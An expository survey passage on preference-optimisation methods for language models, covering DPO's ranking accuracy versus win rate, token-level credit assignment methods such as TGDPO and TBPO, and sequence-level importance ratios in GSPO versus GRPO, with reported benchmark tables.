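DPO trains the log-ratio order directly. The pair with a deficit of 20 and a gain of 15 counts as correct by log-ratio but wrong by probability, because a deficit of 5 remains. Chen and colleagues consider the order by probability more important in practice, because users receive text sampled from the model, not from the ratio. But neither order on a fixed dataset determines what the model writes, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

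### When ranking accuracy and win rate part

Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training and had GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with those of the reference model. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A developer who watched only the loss or the ranking accuracy would have trained for too long.

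They also trained versions in which the reference model's lead counts γ times as much in the loss. With γ = 0 the reference model drops out, and with γ = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO. For the pair with a deficit of 20, the starting weight is 0.88 at γ = 0, 0.50 at γ = 1 and 0.12 at γ = 2, so a larger γ gives less weight to correcting wrong orders. For γ of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. They stopped moving together in models whose weights had changed a lot from their starting values. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. These tests used one model and one dataset, so the two measures may diverge at a different point with other models or datasets.

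Tang and colleagues found an even weaker connection between log-ratio accuracy and win rate when they compared online and offline training. Their offline models classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online models stayed at or slightly below 50% but wrote better completions. Accuracy and win rate were barely correlated even among checkpoints of the offline models. The online model trains on pairs that change as it changes, so it doesn't have to learn which completion is preferred in any fixed set of pairs.

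### The case against ranking by probability

The low accuracies look less damaging because DPO and RLHF were never meant to make a model rank completions by raw probability. Their shared objective also penalises departures from the reference model. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the training works, partly because it motivated many preference losses, and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

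Length also affects the comparison, because a longer reply can be worded in more ways. Suppose a model answers the VPN user with "You're welcome" 5% of the time and with useful advice 95% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings. The short reply is then about 50,000 times as probable as any particular piece of advice. Ranking accuracy on the pair is zero, even though the model gives the kind of answer people preferred 95% of the time.

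A model can also rank a pair correctly but practically never generate either completion. For example, it may give the preferred completion a probability of one in a billion and the rejected one a tenth of that.

Two of the 2024 paper's co-authors later turned this point into a theorem. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for evaluating a model on preferences. If the model always writes one completion and the baseline always writes another, the score must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's. And if a model behaves like one system 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the average of theirs in those proportions, with the same rule for mixtures of prompts and of baselines. Only one form of score meets both conditions:

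$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π₀ is the baseline and h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy does not qualify because it does not account for how often the model would write the completions in the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate, and advise developers to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate.

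The theorem assumes access to people's true preferences, but a measured win rate comes from a particular judge, often another language model that favors long answers, so it can mislead too. The conditions also suit models that generate text. If a developer instead uses a model's probabilities to choose among finished completions, as Liu and colleagues did with *BRIO*, ranking accuracy is the relevant measure.

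Tang and colleagues' test of whether models could classify pairs of their own samples is harder to dismiss. A model at the optimum would have log-ratios that follow the reward, so it would do this well. None of their models, whether trained online or offline, did significantly better than chance. Samples from one model may be close in quality and therefore hard to order, but the result still suggests that the models were far from the optimum on the text they are likely to write, which is the text that matters most.

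### Newer measurements and opposite remedies

More recent models still rank many pairs incorrectly. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, tested several losses on RM-Bench, a set of pairs that varies the style of the better answer. DPO models ranked 90% to 92% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style. The figure was 55% to 59% when the styles matched and only 13% to 19% when the better answer had the worse style. The models' probabilities evidently depend much more on style than on substance.

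The table gives the RM-Bench average, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. AMaPO and α-DPO both add pair-specific margins to SimPO's loss.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, fresh SFT | Llama 3 8B, fresh SFT | Mistral 7B, chat model | Llama 3 8B, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.8 / 15.1% | 54.6 / 18.2% | 53.2 / 26.8% | 53.4 / 40.3% |
| SimPO | 56.5 / 21.5% | 56.9 / 22.0% | 54.9 / 32.1% | 55.7 / 44.7% |
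| α-DPO | 58.4 / 17.2% | 58.2 / 21.7% | 55.2 / 34.2% | 55.0 / 46.6% |
| AMaPO | 58.1 / 24.3% | 58.6 / 26.4% | 55.5 / 34.5% | 56.5 / 46.1% |

DPO, SimPO and AMaPO rank in the same order on accuracy and win rate in every column, which fits Deng and colleagues' view that better ranking leads to better writing. But α-DPO has the best accuracy and the second-worst win rate on the fresh Mistral model, and on the Llama chat model it has the highest win rate but lower accuracy than SimPO. The chat models also rank slightly worse than the freshly trained ones but write much better. Ranking accuracy may therefore help compare similar losses on one starting model, but not compare models.

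Accuracies on UltraFeedback were higher, at 65% to 82% for DPO on the kind of pairs used in training. Accuracy was often higher still on new prompts, probably because those tests paired the best completion with the worst. These numbers are hard to compare with the 2024 results because Deng and colleagues define accuracy by the probability of the whole completion but treat ranking by the per-token average as equivalent. The two differ whenever length changes the ranking, as it does for A and B.

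Researchers have responded in opposite ways to DPO's failure to correct misranked pairs. AMaPO gives a larger margin to pairs whose lead is below the batch average, so that training emphasizes them. *FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight on misranked pairs to emphasize those the model already ranks correctly. AMaPO judges whether a pair is ranked correctly by average log-probability, while FocalPO uses the log-ratio, by which the pair with a deficit of 20 and a gain of 15 already counts as correct.

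An experiment on programming tasks suggests that correcting misranked pairs isn't the main source of DPO's benefit. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) sampled eight possible rejected completions per prompt from each of five sources, then chose among them by their probability under the reference model, matching the choices on length and on the share of unit tests passed. For all five sources, choosing less probable rejected completions improved the results, even though the reference model is more likely to rank such pairs correctly before training, which leaves fewer to correct. The result also fits poorly with the squeezing account, which predicts that pushing down improbable completions does the most damage.

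The ranking accuracy of separate reward models also only partly predicts how much a language model improves when trained with them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports this result from online reinforcement learning with 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts. Versions of the measure that account for whether an error would harm training predicted improvement better. Improbable outputs in the test pairs did not seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation, so weighting pairs by how often a model would write them may not be enough to make ranking accuracy a good predictor.

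## Assigning a whole-output preference to single tokens

A preference label covers a whole completion, but a few words may have decided it. A 300-token answer can lose a comparison because of one wrong date. DPO still pushes down the probability of all 300 tokens, including the correct facts and the grammar around them, and it pushes up the probability of every token in the winning answer, including any mistakes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens affected the preference, for better or worse.

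In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score the individual tokens of 1,000 samples. In preferred answers to instructions, 35.6% of the tokens carried 80% of the total reward. In question answering, half the tokens carried more than 80%. These scores are GPT-4's guesses. They show a milder imbalance than the wrong-date example, since a third of a 300-token answer is still about 100 tokens.

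### How DPO's score splits over tokens

Like the sequence log-probability, DPO's score is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each token has its own log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the token more probable at that position. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of these log-ratios for each of the two completions, so its gradient weights the log-probability of every token in a completion equally. The effects are less uniform in practice, because the gradients cancel on any opening words the completions share, and the probabilities of tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly change.

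Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that this sum already assigns credit. They treat writing as a series of decisions, one per token, and show that the optimal model satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and r is the reward for the next token. V* is the value of a partial text, meaning the most reward, net of the KL penalty, that a model can expect from there on. If all the reward comes at the end, r is zero for every token but the last, and each earlier token's log-ratio is the change in value that the token causes. Summing the equation over a completion cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the bare prompt. The prompt's value then cancels between the two completions, as Z(x) did in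 the original derivation, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a model names a city and then writes a punctuation mark. Judges prefer answers with "Paris" to answers with "Lyon" three times out of four, whatever the mark. With β = 1, the optimal model looks like this:

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.41 |
| Lyon | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
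| Full stop, after either city | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exclamation mark, after either city | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The judges rated only whole answers, yet all the credit goes to the name of the city.

The argument assumes that a completion's reward is the sum of its token rewards, that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both completions answer the same prompt and run to the end of the text. Its most demanding assumption is that training reaches the optimum. If the data contain only one pair, with "Paris." preferred to "Lyon!", the model can lower the loss just as well by making the full stop more probable after "Paris" as by making "Paris" more probable. It can learn that the punctuation doesn't matter only from pairs in which the marks are swapped. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how closely the learned credit matches the true credit.

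The paper's evidence for credit assignment in a real model is a handful of examples from Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. In one, a correct summary of a post about a job offer was edited to change the salary to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios changed clearly at both errors and barely elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the paper does not measure how often the log-ratios locate errors this well.

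Beam search gives indirect evidence that the log-probabilities of a DPO model reflect the value of unfinished text. If they do, searching for more probable text should also find better text. On 256 posts, a beam of width 5 improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10% to 15%. Wider beams produced much longer summaries and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the learned values are only roughly right.

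### Learning a reward for each token

The alternative is to estimate each token's share of the preference explicitly. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a separate model that gives every token a reward between 0 and 1. For summarisation, they sample three summaries of an article, rank them with the automatic metric Meteor, and fit the token rewards so that the summaries' combined scores make that ranking likely under the Plackett–Luce model.

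The token rewards can be combined into one score using a sum, an average, or a soft version of the maximum or minimum. Because the rewards are positive, a sum favours long texts. The average worked best for summaries. The soft maximum did worst, probably because a summary can contain a few good words and still be poor.

The rewards then weight the reference summary's tokens in the ordinary likelihood loss. If four tokens have rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets 75% of the weight instead of the 25% it would get under equal weighting. With T5-small, the method scored 40.9 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, against 38.9 for SFT and 39.2 for PPO. On XSum, it scored 33.6, against 31.8 for SFT and at most 28.2 for PPO. PPO is a weak baseline on XSum because it did worse than SFT. Replacing the token rewards with one reward per summary removed most of the method's advantage. The experiments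 did not include a comparison with DPO.

### Reusing a DPO model's token scores

If DPO assigns credit even roughly, a DPO model can supply the token scores for another round of training. Selective preference optimization (SePO), which Yang and colleagues propose alongside the GPT-4 analysis, first trains a small model with DPO on part of the data and uses it to calculate every token's log-ratio in the full dataset. It then keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each preferred completion and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. Finally, it trains the target model with a logistic loss over the average log-probabilities of only those tokens.

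The paper reports that SePO outperformed competing methods on three benchmarks with five target models, and that the small model could guide models up to 16.8 times its size. SePO also drops the reference model and normalises by length, as SimPO does, so token selection may not account for the whole gain. A theorem in the paper states that a DPO model trained on a random subset of the data underestimates the reward on average. But the proof assumes that such a model has the right probabilities on average, which does not follow from the subset being random.

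Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, keep all the tokens and weight them. They first train an ordinary DPO model and take each token's score r̂ from it. In the loss, ρ_t stands for the log-ratio of token t under the model in training:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in y^{+}}\beta(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\,\rho_t \;-\; \sum_{t\in y^{-}}\beta(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\,\rho_t\Big)$$

With α = 0.5, a token with a score of +0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in the preferred completion and 0.8 in the rejected one. Because the weights stay positive, the loss still raises the probability of bad tokens in preferred completions, but less strongly. Zhu and colleagues write that training lowers the probability of these tokens, which doesn't match the positive weights.

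The derivation also drops a term that nobody can compute, because the term does not depend on the model being trained. Dropping it does not change the direction of training for a single pair. With many pairs and mixed labels, however, the term would affect how far apart the two scores should end up, so the practical loss does not have exactly the same optimum as the theoretical one.

The method beat DPO on both main tests in all four settings. PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that labelled the training pairs:

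| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

TGDPO also kept its performance under longer training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO dropped to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, level with the starting model, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%.

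These gains may not depend on accurate token scores. Using scores from a DPO model with a 34.8% win rate led to a win rate of 42.8%, and using scores from one with a 41.7% win rate led to 43.9%, which is only slightly higher. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the loss benefits from something other than knowing which tokens matter. Shuffling the scores within each completion would distinguish the two explanations.

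*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization (2025)* argues that weighting should help because the KL penalty limits how far a model can move from the reference, and DPO uses part of that movement on tokens that do not affect the reward. In the example with the two cities, the optimal model gives punctuation the same probabilities as the reference does. The wasted movement must therefore come from limited data or imperfect training, which are the conditions under which developers use DPO.

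### Token-level DPO and the TBPO objection

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, rewrite the training objective one position at a time. At each position, the model gains from choosing a token that is better than the reference model's average choice, and it pays a KL penalty. The loss that follows from this is

$$-\log\sigma(u-\delta), \qquad \delta = \beta\,\big[D(y^{-})-D(y^{+})\big]$$

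where u is DPO's usual score difference and D(y) adds up the KL divergence between the reference model's and the trained model's next-token predictions along a completion. Suppose u = 1 and β = 0.1, and the divergence is 8 along the rejected completion and 3 along the preferred one. Then δ is 0.5, and the loss rises from DPO's 0.31 to 0.47.

Token-level DPO (TDPO) is designed to keep the model's predictions along the rejected completion close to the reference model's, but it does not estimate any token's share of the credit. Zeng and colleagues had seen these predictions drift much faster under DPO than those along the preferred completion. They report that TDPO balances reward and diversity better than DPO on film reviews and dialogue.

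Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that methods such as TDPO still fit a preference model for whole sequences. The loss adds up everything into one number per completion and applies one sigmoid, so nothing directly requires a good choice at each token. Their own method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), gives each position a separate penalty. It compares the t-th token of the preferred completion with the t-th token of the rejected one, and averages the penalties up to the end of the shorter completion. Let g_t be the gain at position t, the preferred token's log-ratio minus the rejected token's. With the settings in the paper, the penalty works out to

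$$\tfrac14\,(R_t+\log R_t-1), \qquad R_t = \big(w_t\,e^{-g_t}\big)^{\beta}$$

The factor w_t corrects for the different texts that come before the two tokens. If the preferred answer was already ahead, the next token should not get credit for the whole lead. TBPO-Q estimates w_t with a small extra network, and TBPO-A calculates it from KL divergences.

The objection is right about the form of the earlier losses, since TDPO, TGDPO and SePO all put a single number per pair through the sigmoid. But this matters less than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. A model's probabilities for whole completions determine its probabilities for every next token, so a model that reaches the optimum of a sequence-level loss also makes the optimal choice at each token. Whether the loss applies to whole sequences or single tokens can therefore matter only when training falls short of that optimum.

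TBPO also has no token-level judgements to learn from. Its loss applies the whole pair's label at every position, although the paper describes the result as a series of local comparisons rather than copied labels. If judges prefer "Paris." to "Lyon!", the loss treats the full stop as the winner over the exclamation mark. In this example, the correct w_t for TBPO-Q is one third, which exactly accounts for the advantage "Paris" already had over "Lyon". TBPO-A gives a w_t of 1, because neither punctuation mark is better than the average choice in its place. It therefore predicts that each mark wins half the time, while the full stop wins three times out of four under the copied labels. The two variants cannot both be correct models of the same labels.

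The proof that TBPO finds the best choice at each token also wrongly multiplies the chances of winning at each position to get the chance that the whole completion wins. For two equally good completions of 100 tokens, this gives each a chance of less than one in 10³⁰, when it should be one half.

The method nevertheless does well in experiments. The scores below are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

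| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 63.8 | not given |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 1 h 52 min |
| Bregman loss on whole completions | 58.3 | 65.7 | not given |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 5 h 40 min |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 2 h 38 min |

TIS-DPO weights tokens by comparing two auxiliary models, one trained toward the preferred completions and one toward the rejected ones. TBPO beat DPO by about 1.5 points on Mistral and 4 on Llama. The same family of penalties did worse than DPO when applied to whole completions, so moving from completions to tokens seems to matter more than changing the penalty. Setting w_t to 1 for every token lowered the Llama score to 68.4, about halfway between DPO and the full method.

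Part of TBPO's lead over DPO may come from tuning, because Nguyen and colleagues ran DPO only with β = 0.1. In the TGDPO experiments, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7 points. TBPO also depends on clean labels. With 10% of the training labels reversed, it scored about 67.5 on Llama, slightly below TDPO with correct labels.

On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, TBPO-A's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% for DPO. TBPO's answers were also shorter.

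### Sentences and segments as a middle unit

Unlike most single tokens, a sentence can be true or false by itself. Assigning the preference to sentences also makes the statistical problem easier, because one judgement of a 300-token answer might then have to cover only 15 sentences instead of 300 tokens.

The researchers behind the learned token rewards moved in this direction. In a 2025 update to their paper, Yang and colleagues report results for PPO with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, comparing token-level rewards with a single reward for the whole completion:

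| Starting model and reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, whole completion | 40.8% | 36.6% | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, tokens | 45.8% | 49.3% | 7.93 |
| Llama 3 SFT, whole completion | 21.2% | 18.7% | 7.11 |
| Llama 3 SFT, tokens | 23.8% | 26.0% | 7.13 |

Single tokens still seemed too fine a unit, so the follow-up work proposes one reward for each segment of text that is complete in meaning. The table supports using finer rewards over a single final one, but it does not show how much segment-level rewards improve on token-level ones.

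### The choice of unit in reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a prominent change went the other way, from tokens to whole completions, but it concerned a different quantity, the importance ratio. When developers take several training steps on one batch of samples, the model changes between steps, so the algorithm reweights the old samples by this ratio, which is the probability under the current model divided by the probability under the model that wrote the text.

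GRPO calculates this ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, replace it with one ratio per completion:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. Before clipping, GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, while GSPO weights all four by their geometric mean, 1.02. Clipping then ignores tokens (in GRPO) or whole completions (in GSPO) whose probability has moved too far. In the Qwen experiments, GRPO stopped raising a token in a good completion once its ratio passed 1.27, while GSPO dropped the entire completion once the geometric mean passed 1.0004. A completion of 1,000 tokens reaches that limit when it becomes about 1.5 times as probable.

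Zheng and colleagues argue that an importance ratio corrects a distribution only when averaged over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so the ratio mostly adds noise, which accumulates over long completions and can ruin the model. They conclude that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. GSPO's ratio is also inexact, because it raises the full probability ratio to the power 1/|y|. The full ratio would be the exact correction, but it varies too much to use.

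They tested GRPO and GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. After each update, about 10% of the subnetworks that processed a given text were different, so the token ratios swung widely. GRPO converged properly only when they forced the model to reuse the old subnetworks. GSPO did not need this and learned faster on mathematics and programming, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training in a study of agents.

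*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) later removed GSPO's ratio as a weight but kept the clipping of whole completions. On the same 30-billion-parameter architecture, the learning curves with and without this weight mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's effect comes mostly from the clipping.

The Qwen team itself then gave token-level objectives a partial defence. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t and expand the product:

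$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

When the δ_t are small, the gradient of the token-level objective is therefore close to that of the sequence-level one. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more probable, the product of their probability ratios is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If each becomes 0.1% more probable, the values are 2.72 and 2.00. The approximation is also less accurate when the generation and training software calculate slightly different probabilities. In experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, a simple method with token-level ratios was the most stable when the model trained on fresh samples. With older samples, it also needed clipping and the reuse of subnetworks. Token-level ratios are therefore usable if the model is still close to the one that generated the samples.

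The case for GSPO is compatible with the case for token-level preference methods. GSPO pools the correction for old samples across each completion, but like GRPO it gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so it does not change credit assignment. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO for obscuring differences between tokens and proposes mixing its sequence-level ratio with GRPO's token-level ratio. Zheng and colleagues had already described a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps one ratio per completion but allows a separate advantage for each token. A developer could combine this variant with learned token rewards.

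Researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate token-level credit reliably. PPO estimates it with a value model, but the Qwen team omits value models because it found no general and scalable way to make them reliable. The PPO results with token rewards suggest that finer credit can help at 8 billion parameters, but those results come from instruction following, where answers are much shorter than long chains of reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes credit assignment from a single final reward as an active research problem.

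Researchers in reinforcement learning are also trying to optimise over units larger than a token but smaller than a completion. *SSPO* (2025) uses parts of sentences. GSPO makes no distinction between the stages of a long chain of reasoning, so *HISPO* (2026) divides a completion into segments using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.
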